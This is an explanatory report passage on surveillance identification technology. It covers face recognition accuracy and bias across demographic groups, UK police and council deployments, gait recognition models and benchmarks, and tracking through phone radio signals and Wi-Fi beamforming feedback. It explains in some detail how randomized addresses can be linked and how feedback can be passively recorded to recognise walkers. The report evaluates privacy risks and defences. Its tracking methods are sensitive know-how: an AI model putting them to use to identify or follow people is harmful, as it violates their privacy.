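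Much of the difference between these figures and accuracy on the street comes from the images. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warns that its lowest error rates come from cooperative mugshots and that accuracy falls in other conditions. In a standard portrait, the head should be within about 5 degrees of straight ahead, but people in a street look sideways, walk behind each other and blur as they move. The system may also compress the video to save space. NIST's *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* explains that these problems also bring strangers' scores closer to those of genuine matches.

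The best software has become much better at matching faces seen from awkward angles. Grother put his own 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with later photographs. In the 2026 version of this demonstration, a full-profile photograph of him returned the portrait as the top match, with a high score.

NIST has also tested face recognition on video. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, compare the best algorithms from 2015 and 2024 on the same recordings of moving people. For each scene, they set the threshold to allow a fixed number of false positives.

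| Scene | People in the gallery | Length of video | False positives allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-boarding gate | 48,000 | 18 minutes | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 48 minutes | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 hours | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 133 hours | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 48 hours | 10 | 35% | 5% |
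| Television footage | 935 | 12 hours | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The concourse is the closest of these to a busy station with a large watchlist, and its 5% miss rate is a big improvement on 35%, but only 50 actors appeared in it, so 5% is very few people. The television footage is hardest because celebrities often have their heads turned and the gallery pictures are also informal. All these results are the best from 31 algorithms, and a police force may be using an older or weaker one.

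Faces can be recognised from much farther away than the 5 metres given for Hanwha Vision's wide-angle camera. Hom and colleagues found that, with a long lens and cooperative people, recognition was possible at 300 metres even through turbulent air, though accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres and beyond.

### Who gets the false alerts

False alerts affect some groups more than others, and in the National Physical Laboratory test Black women received by far the most. The rates in the table are for the full watchlist of 180,000 and exclude 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity.

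| Group | Volunteers | Detected, threshold 55 | False alerts, threshold 55 | False alerts, threshold 50 | False alerts, threshold 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 60 | 87.8% | 0.83% | 2.67% | 10.24% |
| Black men | 51 | 94.3% | 0.20% | 0.59% | 3.14% |
| Asian women | 53 | 89.2% | 0% | 0% | 4.34% |
| Asian men | 45 | 92.4% | 0.22% | 0.44% | 2.00% |
| White women | 82 | 88.8% | 0% | 0% | 0.24% |
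| White men | 86 | 86.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.35% |

At a threshold of 40, false alert rates differed statistically significantly by ethnicity, sex and age. The rate was 4.31% for women and 1.52% for men. By age, it was 1.21% for those aged 12 to 20, 5.54% for those aged 21 to 29, 4.16% for those aged 30 to 41 and 0.88% for those over 41. Detection rates at a threshold of 55 varied much less, from 86.9% in the youngest group to 92.2% among those aged 30 to 41, and showed no statistically significant differences by ethnicity, sex or age.

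The laboratory judged the system equitable at a threshold of 55 because the difference in false alerts between groups was not statistically significant. But the test had little chance of detecting a difference, because it produced only seven false alerts at that setting, all involving three volunteers (an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man). The group averages imply that the woman set off five of the seven, on half of her ten walks. At a threshold of 50, Black women accounted for about 16 of the 21 false alerts, although they were 15% of the volunteers.

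Because false alerts cluster, someone who closely resembles a person on the list may set off an alert nearly every time they pass, even when the overall false alert rate is only one in 57,000. The testers' list had roughly equal numbers of images from each of the six groups. A list with more Black women on it would probably produce more false matches for Black women in the crowd.

Whether a setting is judged equitable also depends on how many false alerts the police consider acceptable. Guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests a rate below one in 1,000 in most operations. With 18,000 images on the watchlist and a threshold of 50, the expected rate for Black women is about one in 375, so the laboratory judged that setting inequitable. With 1,800 images, the rate is one in 3,750, which is within the suggested limit, although the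 gap between Black women and everyone else is proportionally the same. With 18,000 images and a threshold of 55, the rate for Black women would be about one in 1,200, just within the limit, but this estimate is based on a single volunteer.

Software other than Corsight's also has uneven false match rates. In an example Grother gives from NIST's data, the threshold was meant to produce a 0.2% false positive rate, but one in 16 searches for women born in East Asia returned another East Asian woman. For men born in Eastern Europe, the false match rate was about one in 1,300.

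UK police have had a similar problem with retrospective searches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates the software police use to search the Police National Database, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan, which was released in 2020. After the results came out, the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners criticised a "concerning in-built bias". It knew of no case in which the bias had done harm but said this was "more by luck than design", according to the news site DIGIT. The ICO complained that nobody had told it about the problem. The laboratory has since tested an Idemia algorithm for a new national matching service, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

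### Where police and councils use it

The Met ran a six-month pilot in Croydon, in south London, with cameras mounted on lampposts and other street fixtures instead of the usual vans. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Register, says staff monitored the cameras remotely while officers on the ground looked for the people who had been matched. Over 470,000 people passed the cameras, and the police made 173 arrests. One arrest led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender.

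The Met next plans to use permanent cameras on Oxford Street in the West End, starting in December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a digest of local reporting. British Transport Police began a pilot at London Underground stations in August, starting at Victoria. Biometric Update reports that Essex Police paused its deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. Evaluations of Corsight's software followed.

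Some councils now run face recognition on their own CCTV. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) reports, from freedom of information requests, that North Tyneside has it on 193 cameras, many of them in housing blocks. The council checks faces on all of these cameras against watchlists, and Northumbria Police can ask it to add people. Its stated purposes include finding vulnerable people and tracking "suspicious persons and activity", a much broader category than people wanted for a crime.

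Preston has face recognition enabled on 130 cameras but told Liberty Investigates that it uses a watchlist on only one, in a council contact centre, to look for people banned from the town hall. A camera without a watchlist cannot raise such an alert, though some products, such as Hanwha Vision's, can still save face embeddings for later searches. Neither council consulted the public first. Harlow has announced a similar network, and Hammersmith and Fulham plans live recognition in ten busy areas but had not switched it on by August 2026.

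Counts of councils that use face recognition are not fully reliable. Cambridgeshire, Blaby and Buckinghamshire told the website Comparitech that they used it, then told Liberty Investigates that they did not. One possible reason is that many AI cameras have the function built in, even if the buyer never turns it on.

### What an arrest count leaves out

The Croydon figures work out at about one arrest for every 2,700 people who passed the cameras. This rate doesn't measure the software's accuracy, because it depends heavily on how many wanted people live or shop nearby, how many names the police put on the list and whether enough officers are free to respond. The same software would produce fewer arrests per scan in a quieter town.

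Arrests are also a poor measure of correct matches. The system may correctly match someone officers have no reason to arrest, such as a vulnerable person they were looking for. Or it may match the wrong person, and officers may [arrest them by mistake](#).

The number of false alerts can't be worked out from the 173 arrests. To measure it, the police would have to record every alert and check whether the person was the one on the list. At the rates in the UK test, with a threshold of 55, 470,000 passes would produce about 82 false alerts with 18,000 images on the list and about 8 with 1,800.

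Missed people are harder to count, because when the system fails to recognise someone on the list, there is no alert to review, and the deletion rule removes that person's face data along with everyone else's. The 173 arrests in the Croydon pilot would be an impressive result if 200 wanted people had walked through during that time, but if 2,000 had, the system and the officers would have missed most of them. Measuring the miss rate requires sending people whose faces are on the list past the cameras a known number of times, as the testers did with the 401 volunteers.

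## Recognising people by how they walk

A camera can often film someone's walk when it can't get a usable picture of their face because they are too far away, masked or facing the other way. Gait recognition compares recordings of people walking and relies on the gait cycle, which runs from one foot touching the ground until the same foot touches it again and takes most adults about a second. Stride length, rhythm and arm swing differ between people, but so do build and posture, and the camera records them all together.

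### From a video clip to an embedding

Most systems first extract silhouettes from the video. A tracker follows the person, and a segmentation network marks their pixels in each frame, leaving a white shape on a black background. The software then centres each silhouette and scales it to a standard size, often 64 by 44 pixels, so that distance from the camera matters less. Scaling also removes most of the information about the person's height.

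Removing colour makes the network less dependent on clothes. In *MMGait*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of network on full-colour video and on silhouettes, then tested both versions on 715 other people. The colour version ranked the right person first in 99.2% of searches when people had put on a backpack, but in only 38.5% when they had changed clothes. For the silhouette version, the figures were 94.0% and 47.0%.

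Segmentation errors carry over into every later step. *RobustGait* (2025) reports that the choice of segmentation software alone can bias a comparison between gait models.

Other systems use skeletons. A pose-estimation network finds the joints in each frame, and the system compares how their positions change. This discards more information about clothing than a silhouette does, but *Sketch It Out* (2026) points out that it also discards most of the body's shape. In tests by Hou and colleagues, the best skeleton results were 56.1% with a backpack and 33.7% after a change of clothes, each from a different model. Both were well below the silhouette model's results.

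The network then turns each silhouette into numbers, usually with a separate list for each horizontal strip of the body, and pools these lists over the clip. A common form of pooling is

z_p = max_t h_p(x_t)

where x_t is the silhouette in frame t and h_p(x_t) is the list for strip p. The software takes the maximum separately for each number in the list. Suppose one number rises with the gap between the feet and has the values 2, 9 and 5 in three frames. The pooled value is 9, and it would still be 9 if the frames came in another order. A clip of about 30 frames covers roughly one gait cycle at 25 frames a second.

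The pooled lists together form the embedding, and the system searches the gallery for the nearest embedding. Developers train the network with the same identity and triplet losses used for body matching.

### What the main models changed

GaitSet (2019) treats the silhouettes as an unordered set and pools them as above, so it can handle clips of any length. *Gait Recognition in the Wild with Multi-hop Temporal Switch* (2022) criticises this approach for losing useful timing information. GaitPart (2020) processes the horizontal strips separately at an earlier stage, so that leg and shoulder features don't mix. It also looks for short patterns across neighbouring frames.

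GaitBase returns to a simpler design, applying ordinary image convolutions and then pooling over time and strips. *OpenGait* (2022) introduced it and also reran earlier models under the same conditions, finding that some of the original papers' conclusions did not hold. DeepGaitV2 is deeper, with 22 layers, and its main versions use convolutions that span several frames, so they can learn from the order of movements.

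The table gives rank-1 accuracy on three standard collections. The figures come from Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition*, and the clothes-changing test by Hou and colleagues. CASIA-B contains 124 people filmed in a laboratory, walking normally, with a bag and in a coat. Gait3D has 4,000 people filmed by 39 supermarket cameras, and GREW has 26,345 people filmed by 882 cameras, mostly outdoors.

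| Model | CASIA-B | Gait3D | GREW | MMGait, changed clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GaitSet | 84.2% | 36.7% | 46.3% | 29.9% |
| GaitPart | 88.8% | 28.2% | 44.0% | 33.1% |
| GaitBase | 89.8% | 64.6% | 60.1% | 45.0% |
| DeepGaitV2 | 89.6% | 74.4% | 77.7% | 47.0% |
| α-Gait | 94.8% | 76.3% | 81.2% | Not tested |

Laboratory scores are a poor guide to which gait-recognition model will work best on real-world footage. GaitPart beats GaitSet on CASIA-B, a laboratory dataset, but does worse on the real-world datasets Gait3D and GREW, perhaps because fine details of movement are unreliable when the silhouettes are rough. DeepGaitV2 is no better than GaitBase on laboratory data, but it scores about 10 points higher on Gait3D and 18 points higher on GREW.

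α-Gait, the model that Huang and colleagues propose, adds text descriptions of eight phases of the gait cycle, such as "initial contact" and "mid swing", to help the network pick out the relevant frames. Adding the same method to a model that combines silhouettes with skeletons raised the Gait3D score to 78.1%.

Even the Gait3D and GREW scores may overstate how well gait recognition works. *Cross-Covariate Gait Recognition* (Zou, Fan and colleagues, 2023) points out that such collections average at most about seven clips per person, filmed over a short time in a limited area, so many of the matches are easy. Filming the public for this purpose also raises an ethical problem, since the researchers relied on signs to tell people about it.

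### A 94.2% score in competition

The International Competition on Human Identification at a Distance tests gait recognition every year. A team from Fujitsu won the 2025 edition, the latest with published results, with 94.2% rank-1 accuracy (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Human Identification at a Distance*). The test covers 859 people, with one reference walk and one test walk each, so the winning system misidentified about 50 of them. The two walks can differ in camera angle, clothing and carried objects.

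The organisers supplied silhouettes but no training set, so the teams trained on other collections. The top nine teams all used DeepGaitV2, but their scores ranged from 77.6% to 94.2%. Much of the difference came from training data and preparation. The Fujitsu team removed damaged silhouettes, turned the bodies upright and combined several models. Its system reached 93.8% with public training data, and adding a private collection of 1,006 people raised that to 94.2%. The top two teams also trained further on the competition's 859 reference walks.

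Some of the methods would be hard to use on a street. The fourth and fifth teams matched all the test walks to the reference walks at once and limited how often each person could be chosen. This helps when everyone appears exactly once, but an operator watching a station can't assume that.

Every person in the test also has a reference walk, so the competition is closed-set and the 94.2% doesn't measure false alarms. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the data lacks bad weather, dense crowds and low-resolution footage. They also want future editions to report more than rank-1 accuracy.

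### What makes a walk harder to recognise

Zou and colleagues filmed 970 people with 33 cameras under 53 walking conditions, so the effect of each condition can be measured. The gallery in the results below contains normal walks by about 400 people. ParsingGait is their version of DeepGaitV2 that takes a map of body parts, such as the hair and left leg, instead of a plain silhouette.

| Test walk | DeepGaitV2, rank-1 | ParsingGait, rank-1 |
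|---|---|---|
| A second normal walk | 82.3% | 90.7% |
| Carrying a bag | 75.4% | 86.1% |
| Hands in pockets | 74.8% | 83.9% |
| Carrying a heavy box (8 to 15 kg) | 69.7% | 81.9% |
| Going down stairs | 65.4% | 76.7% |
| Walking fast, close to a trot | 60.7% | 74.1% |
| Holding an umbrella | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Wearing a thick coat | 53.5% | 66.8% |
| Standing still | 45.0% | 60.9% |
| Walking in a group | 32.6% | 39.4% |
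| Fast, with a coat, umbrella and bag | 27.6% | 35.7% |
| Normal walk, seen from directly overhead | 8.4% | 32.0% |

People are especially difficult to recognise by gait in a group because they hide parts of each other's bodies. Camera height affects accuracy much more than whether the camera sees the front or side. DeepGaitV2's accuracy averaged 86.4% with cameras tilted down by 5 degrees and 75.1% at 75 degrees, but it almost failed from directly above, where the legs are barely visible. Its accuracy was 42.5% when both the gallery and the test walks could come from any condition.

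These figures leave out some ordinary changes. Each person completed all the walks in about two hours, so their weight, health and habits had no time to change. The table also doesn't cover different shoes or injuries. Illness and injury can alter a walk. A limp changes how long each foot stays on the ground, and doctors use gait to help diagnose strokes and Parkinson's disease. It is less clear how much these changes would lower a silhouette model's accuracy, because the person's build may stay the same.

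### Movement or body shape?

DeepGaitV2's 45.0% accuracy on people standing still is high for a system designed to recognise walking, since a random guess among 400 people would be right 0.25% of the time. Some of the fall from 82.3% is probably due to the different outline of a standing body rather than the lack of movement.

Other experiments suggest that shape matters a lot. *On Learning Disentangled Representations for Gait Recognition* (2019) found that body-shape features worked well even from a single frame, and that accuracy improved little beyond about ten frames, less than half a typical gait cycle. GaitSet reached 84.2% on CASIA-B without using the order of the frames.

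Movement alone can identify people when the measurements are good enough. *Understanding Person Identification Through Gait* (Hanisch, Muschter and colleagues, 2022) used motion-capture recordings of 57 people, each wearing 62 markers. One average pose per stride was enough to identify 91% of the strides correctly. Accuracy did not fall when the researchers removed static body proportions and kept the movement. The legs alone gave 100% accuracy, and the head alone just under 60%.

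Information about body shape and movement overlaps, since leg length affects stride length, so removing one doesn't make a person anonymous. The overlap also makes it hard to hide gait in video without making the walk look unnatural.

Silhouettes show movement much less directly than markers do. *MHRGait* (2026) notes that movement appears in them only as changes in the outline, which a coat or a bag can also cause. Still, networks can learn from the order of frames. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026) used videos of basketball free throws rather than walking, and found that shuffling the frames hurt recognition more when the network was given only silhouettes.

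Current silhouette systems probably recognise people by a mixture of build, posture and movement, with build and posture contributing a large part, so walking differently may not be enough to avoid recognition. In tests by Zou and colleagues, a thick coat lowered accuracy more than walking at close to a trot.

### Recognising the same person weeks later

Most gait tests use reference and test walks from the same day. *MultiGait* (Todt, Dissert and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this inflates the results. The study recorded 199 people in a laboratory in Karlsruhe with eight types of sensor: video, depth, near-infrared and thermal cameras, lidar, radar and two kinds of Wi-Fi measurement. A depth camera measures the distance to each point in its view, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses.

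The researchers placed each type of sensor in four positions. One was at about hip height beside the walking path. For most sensors, the other three were 2.2 metres up, like ceiling-mounted surveillance cameras. Each participant walked normally, fast, with a backpack, with a crate of bottles and through a turnstile, for a total of 120 walks per session. The first session was in November 2024, and some people returned in February 2025, March 2025 or both. In all, 36 people took part twice and 28 three times.

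In the same-session test, the software trained on most of a person's walks and had to identify the rest. In the cross-session test, it had to identify walks from the second session after training only on the other walks. The researchers tried several recognition systems for most sensors, and the table shows the best result for each sensor.

| Sensor | Same session, best position | Different session, best position | Different session, hip height |
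|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 100.0% | 78.4% | 74.5% |
| Depth camera | 100.0% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Video camera | 100.0% | 73.2% | 58.6% |
| Thermal camera | 100.0% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| Near-infrared camera | 100.0% | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| Radar | 83.4% | 9.1% | 4.0% |
| Wi-Fi, channel state | 99.6% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Wi-Fi, beamforming feedback | 99.3% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The test looks almost solved within a session, but no result reaches 80% across sessions, and Todt and colleagues conclude that radar and Wi-Fi do not perform significantly better than chance. That seems slightly too strong for radar, whose best result was 9.1%, compared with about 0.5% for guessing among 199 people. Still, 9.1% is far too low to identify people reliably.

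The researchers suspect that the radar and Wi-Fi systems learned the conditions of a particular session along with the person. It is unclear whether better software could fix this or the signals contain too little stable information. This drop is also a reason for caution about the Wi-Fi identification attack discussed with other radio signals.

Some earlier claims for these sensors were also based on very small groups. One radar system had a published accuracy of 90% on ten people. In the MultiGait recordings, it scored 81.0% at hip height with ten people, but only 23.3% with all 199, even within one session.

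### Sensors sold as private

In the MultiGait results, lidar identified people across sessions more accurately than video from all four positions, and depth cameras did so from three. Thermal cameras were 13 points better than video at hip height but up to 9 points worse from the other positions. These results undercut the claim, made by researchers and manufacturers, that all three sensors are more private than video for uses such as counting people or detecting falls.

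Depth cameras and lidar do well at gait recognition because the software needs only a silhouette. A depth camera can produce a clean one by subtracting an image of the empty room, while with ordinary video the software has to separate the person from a background that may have similar colours. The comparison leaves out the faces and clothes that video also records, so a video camera can still reveal more overall. But replacing it with a depth camera or lidar doesn't prevent identification.

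Hou and colleagues found much the same with 715 people who were not in the training data. After a change of clothes, accuracy was 55.6% with lidar, 54.8% with near-infrared video and 42.9% with depth, compared with 47.0% with ordinary silhouettes. Their software could also search lidar recordings using a silhouette from ordinary video. The top result was right 59.6% of the time if the person had put on a backpack and 24.8% if they had changed clothes. A lidar system could therefore sometimes identify someone who had been enrolled only from video.

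A sensor that is nearly useless alone can still help to identify people. Radar images alone gave 1.2% accuracy in the clothes-changing test, but adding them to silhouettes raised accuracy from 47.0% to 60.1%. A privacy assessment that considers each sensor separately would miss this combined effect.

The MultiGait study has limits that affect how widely its numbers apply. It recorded one person walking at a time in a laboratory with controlled lighting, which makes recognition easier. The participants were 18 to 34 years old, could walk without aids and had been asked not to wear loose clothing or heels. People this similar may be harder to tell apart than the general public, so the study could also understate the risk. It was closed-set and did not test matching between camera positions.

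Only 64 people came back, so the cross-session percentages are less precise than the published margins suggest. Those margins, mostly around one percentage point, come from repeating the training, not from testing different people. If a person's walks tend to be recognised or missed together, a score near 75% could easily change by about ten points with another 64 people. But Todt and colleagues tested all the sensors on the same people, so the comparison between sensors is more reliable than the individual scores.

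### Where gait recognition is in use

There is little independent evidence of gait recognition in everyday use. Hanisch and colleagues cite Associated Press reporting on China as an example of gait recognition used for surveillance alongside face recognition. *RobustGait* describes large-scale deployment as still limited.

Companies are developing gait recognition. Watrix, a Chinese company that specialises in it, sponsored the 2025 competition and supplied the software that made its silhouettes. One Watrix researcher co-wrote the competition paper, as well as *MMGait* and *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition*. Another company, Everspry, entered the competition with a system trained partly on surveillance footage from around offices. None of this shows how many cameras run gait recognition or how often it leads to a correct identification.

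## Phones, Wi-Fi and other radio signals

Radio signals can link sightings of a person in two ways. In the first, a phone, watch or pair of earbuds sends out signals that a receiver can recognise later. This works only while the person carries the device with its radio on. In the second, the person's body disturbs the Wi-Fi signals crossing a room, and researchers have used this disturbance to recognise people who carry no device.

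### What a phone sends out

Every Wi-Fi or Bluetooth radio has a hardware address, or MAC address, a 48-bit number that shows which device sent a message. The manufacturer assigns it, and for years phones used the same one everywhere. Encrypting a Wi-Fi message doesn't hide the address, because devices need to read it to check whether the message is for them.

A phone looks for Wi-Fi networks by sending probe requests, short messages that prompt nearby access points to reply. Any receiver in range can record the phone's address, the time and the signal strength. If phones use permanent addresses, a shopping centre with a dozen receivers could log the route of every phone in the building and recognise the same phones months later. Some older phones also included in these requests the names of networks they had joined, which might include a hotel's or an employer's network.

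Bluetooth devices such as earbuds and watches also broadcast short messages so that other devices can find them. A Bluetooth beacon is usually a fixed transmitter, perhaps on a shop shelf, that broadcasts the same number all day. The beacon only transmits, so detecting a customer depends on an app on their phone. The app picks up the number and can report to the shop which shelf the customer is near, and it may well be linked to the customer's account.

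### What random addresses changed

Phones now generally use a random address when searching for Wi-Fi networks and change it periodically. Many Bluetooth devices change theirs about every 15 minutes. This ended the simplest kind of tracking, because a receiver that only logs addresses will count one phone as several visitors and won't recognise it a week later.

Random addresses protect privacy less once a phone joins a network. Many phones keep one random address for each network, so whoever runs a café's free Wi-Fi can often recognise a returning customer's phone. The 802.11bh amendment to the Wi-Fi standard (IEEE, 2024) also gives trusted networks ways to recognise a device after its address changes, for purposes such as customer support.

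Phones can be tracked even if they never join a network. A phone numbers its messages, so if one address stops at message 1,204 and a new address starts at 1,205 a moment later, they almost certainly belong to the same phone. Researchers have also linked addresses by the list of features a phone supports, the timing of its messages, and Bluetooth identifiers that change at a different moment from the address. Such a clue only has to distinguish the phone from others nearby.

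The IEEE 802.11 Working Group's *IEEE P802.11-Task Group BI (EPP) Meeting Update* says that complying with the Wi-Fi standard "does not sufficiently protect users from user tracking". The group's remedy is another amendment, 802.11bi, which came out on 23 October 2026, according to its *Wireless Local Area Networks*. A drafting document from the group describes part of the method. In each period, the device uses a new address and shifts its message counters by a new amount, so the numbering doesn't continue from the old address. It also disguises timestamps, and the receiver reverses the changes. Few phones or access points can be using this yet.

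### Joining a phone to a person on camera

A radio log can show that a phone was in a corridor, but not who was carrying it. A camera trail has the opposite gap. Software can join the two by comparing times and positions, then choosing the pairing that fits best overall. One way to score a pairing π, which gives each person a different phone, is

D(π) = Σ_i Σ_t | c_i(t) − r_π(i)(t) |

where c_i(t) is the position of person i on camera at time t and r_π(i)(t) is the radio estimate of where that person's supposed phone was. The lowest total wins.

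Suppose three people walk along a corridor and receivers pick up three phones. The numbers in brackets are distances from the entrance, in metres, at 0, 10 and 20 seconds. Each of the other numbers is the sum of the differences between one person's positions and one phone's at those three times.

| | Phone 1 (2, 9, 17) | Phone 2 (1, 13, 24) | Phone 3 (17, 12, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A (0, 10, 20) | 6 | 8 | 35 |
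| Person B (0, 6, 12) | 10 | 20 | 31 |
| Person C (20, 10, 0) | 36 | 46 | 9 |

Person C is easy to pair with phone 3 because both move towards the entrance. Of the six possible pairings, the one with the lowest total difference matches person A with phone 2 (8), B with phone 1 (10) and C with phone 3 (9), for a total of 27. Phone 1 is a closer match for A, with a difference of only 6, but pairing them would leave B with phone 2, a difference of 20, and raise the total to 35.

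This matching relies on movement over time. At 10 seconds all three people are close together, and each of the six pairings totals 8 or 10 metres. Even the margin between 27 and 35 metres is narrow when radio positions are off by several metres, so a real system would do better to track people for longer.

The method also assumes that each person has one of the phones, so the open-set problem arises here too. If person B left theirs at home and phone 1 belongs to someone in the next room, the software will still assign phone 1 to someone in the video unless it has a cutoff for bad matches.

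Once the software has matched a phone to a person on video, it can use the phone's signal to link sightings of that person on two cameras whose views don't overlap. If the phone changes its random address while its owner is in view, the software can also use the video to connect the old address to the new one, which undoes some of the privacy protection that changing addresses provides.

### How well pairing works

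The Vi-Fi project (2022) matched pedestrians to their phones with 81% accuracy in real time and 91% accuracy when it processed the recordings afterwards. *ViFi-Loc* (2022), which reuses those recordings, describes a camera that measured depth up to 20 metres, placed next to a Wi-Fi access point. The phones exchanged distance-measuring messages with the access point three times a second and logged readings from their motion sensors 50 times a second.

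The phones were actively supplying precise distances and motion data. A shop that only picks up signals from passing phones gets neither, so its pairings would probably be less accurate. An app on the phone could supply the motion data. *Fusing Video and Inertial Sensor Data for Walking Person Identification*, a 2018 paper, also used phones' motion sensors, and its participants walked around freely with the phones in their hands or pockets.

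Other recordings are closer to an ordinary crowd, where the system doesn't have a signal for everybody. *Vision Meets Wireless Positioning* (2020) filmed 79 pedestrians for about eleven and a half minutes per camera, but had phone signals for only 29 of them.

Radio can also help when the video is poor. *Fusion of Radio and Camera Sensor Data for Accurate Indoor Positioning* (2023) describes a 40-minute test in a museum, with a camera 10 metres above the floor pointing straight down. The researchers found that people looked too alike in the dim light to tell apart without distinctive hats. Their software used phone signal strength and the assumption that people move smoothly to avoid confusing one person's trail with another's.

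### How a body changes a Wi-Fi signal

A Wi-Fi signal reaches the receiver by many paths at once, some direct and some reflected off walls, furniture and people. Wi-Fi divides its channel into narrow frequencies called subcarriers, and each transmission begins with a pattern that the receiver already knows. The receiver compares the pattern with what actually arrives. Leaving out noise, for subcarrier k it calculates

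H_k = y_k / x_k

where x_k is the known value and y_k is the value received. These are complex numbers, so H_k captures both the change in strength and the shift in the wave's phase. The values for all subcarriers and all pairs of antennas make up the channel state information, or CSI. Wi-Fi needs CSI to correct errors, but the numbers also change as someone walks through the room, in a way that depends on their build and movement.

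Reading CSI usually requires modified firmware, which exists for only a few network cards. Wi-Fi 5 introduced an easier source, beamforming feedback. Wi-Fi 5 access points can use beamforming to steer the signal from several antennas towards one device. The access point first sends a test signal. Each connected device uses it to measure CSI, compresses the result into a set of angles and sends these back as feedback.

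Wi-Fi devices send beamforming feedback unencrypted, so anyone in range can record it with an ordinary Wi-Fi card, without the network's password. One listener can also record feedback from every connected device, each of which gives a different view of the room. *BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) cites an estimate that over half of the Wi-Fi devices in use in 2023 supported beamforming feedback, while fewer than 6% allowed extraction of channel state information (CSI).

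### The BFId experiment

BFId is the first published attack that recognises people from beamforming feedback. The researchers, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), recorded 197 people walking through a laboratory in November 2024. They used TP-Link access points and Intel network cards that anyone can buy. Four devices connected to the access point from different positions, and a computer that had not joined the network recorded their feedback. Technical problems left usable feedback for 161 people and usable CSI for 170.

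Each participant made 40 normal walks, plus 20 in each of four other styles: fast, with a backpack, with a crate of bottles and through a turnstile. A typical normal walk produced about 40 feedback reports, roughly ten a second, each containing 740 numbers. The researchers trained a simple neural network on 80% of each person's normal walks and tested whether it could identify the walker in the rest.

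It was right 99.5% of the time. Trained on only a fifth of the walks, about eight per person, it still scored over 90%. The same kind of network scored 82.4% on CSI, which surprised the researchers because feedback is a compressed version of CSI. They suggest that the compression may remove noise. Discarding many feedback reports barely reduced accuracy, so making devices send them less often would be a poor defence.

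To do this, an attacker needs labelled recordings of each target, made on walks the attacker already knows were theirs. The label could come from the person's phone. Todt and colleagues imagine a state that records people passing a café on ordinary days, carrying their phones, and later recognises them on the way to a protest after they have left the phones at home. Random addresses make such labels harder to collect, unless the phone regularly joins the café's network. A camera at the door could supply labels instead.

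The test was also closed-set, so the 99.5% says nothing about false matches in a crowd.

### Other walking styles and viewpoints

A network trained only on normal walks could still identify people reliably from their feedback in the other four styles, though slightly less accurately for fast walking and the turnstile. Accuracy with CSI dropped much more, to 50% to 60% with a backpack or crate and about 10% for fast walking and the turnstile.

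The position of the connected device mattered far more. Accuracy was high for all four positions when the training and test walks used the same position, and only slightly lower when the device was in the neighbouring room. But when the researchers trained on one position and tested on another, accuracy mostly fell below 5%. The best of these cross-position results was just over 25%, between two devices mounted in the same place at different heights.

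This is a serious obstacle in a real café, where many of the connected devices are customers' phones and laptops that move around and leave. An attacker would do better with a device that stays in place, such as a television or printer. KIT's press release *The Spy Who Came in from the WiFi* (2025) says the study's method worked regardless of perspective, but this is true only if the attacker has training recordings from the same perspective.

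### The same people on another day

All of a participant's walks for BFId were recorded in one visit of at most an hour. In the same group's MultiGait study, BFId's accuracy fell to about chance on a different day. MultiGait's high scores within one session provide little independent confirmation, because its first recordings were made in the same month as BFId's, with nearly the same number of people and the same models of equipment.

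The original study checked for this kind of problem by recording the empty room between participants and running the trained network on those recordings. If the network had learned only the state of the room, it should have labelled the empty room as the person recorded just before or after. It did so only 2.3% of the time, so the room alone is unlikely to explain the 99.5% result. But the network could still have relied on things that change from day to day, such as a person's shoes and clothes, or on how a body interacts with one exact arrangement of the room.

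In another MultiGait test, Todt and colleagues used beamforming feedback to tell four kinds of walking apart, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Accuracy was 65% to 82% if the network had trained on other walks by the same people, but only 34% to 39% for new people. The network again seems to learn patterns closely tied to the particular recordings.

The evidence therefore supports recognising someone within the same hour, in a place where the devices haven't moved and one person walks through at a time. Nobody has shown that beamforming feedback can pick out a regular passer-by week after week. Cheap equipment also struggles with groups. Custance, Khan and Parkinson (2026), in *Why Commodity WiFi Sensors Fail at Multi-Person Gait Identification*, tested low-cost ESP32 sensors, which read CSI, and concluded that the main limit was measurement quality rather than the software used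 to separate people.

For most people, the phone in their pocket is a much bigger tracking risk than the way their body disturbs Wi-Fi. Felix Morsbach, one of the BFId researchers, said in the press release that spies and criminals have easier options, such as getting into CCTV cameras or video doorbells. But better software could make Wi-Fi tracking a greater risk. An attacker who controls a router can collect recordings for months, while the MultiGait networks had at most two other sessions per person to learn from. Training on recordings from many days might teach a network to ignore what changes from day to day, if enough of the signal stays the same.

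### What the Wi-Fi sensing standard protects

IEEE (2025) also added sensing to the Wi-Fi standard with the amendment 802.11bf, published on 26 September 2025. The amendment sets out how devices can arrange measurements of their surroundings and share the results, for uses such as detecting presence, motion and gestures. A phone or laptop can have an access point make the measurements for it.

The BFId paper argues that 802.11bf should include effective privacy protection or that Wi-Fi should abandon beamforming altogether. It also discusses narrower fixes, including encrypting the feedback and adding random noise to the signal. Encryption would prevent anyone without the network's credentials from reading the feedback, but it would require changing the standard and might leave some devices incompatible. Noise can disrupt CSI sensing, but researchers have only built prototypes, it can slow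 the network, and its effect on feedback-based attacks is unknown.

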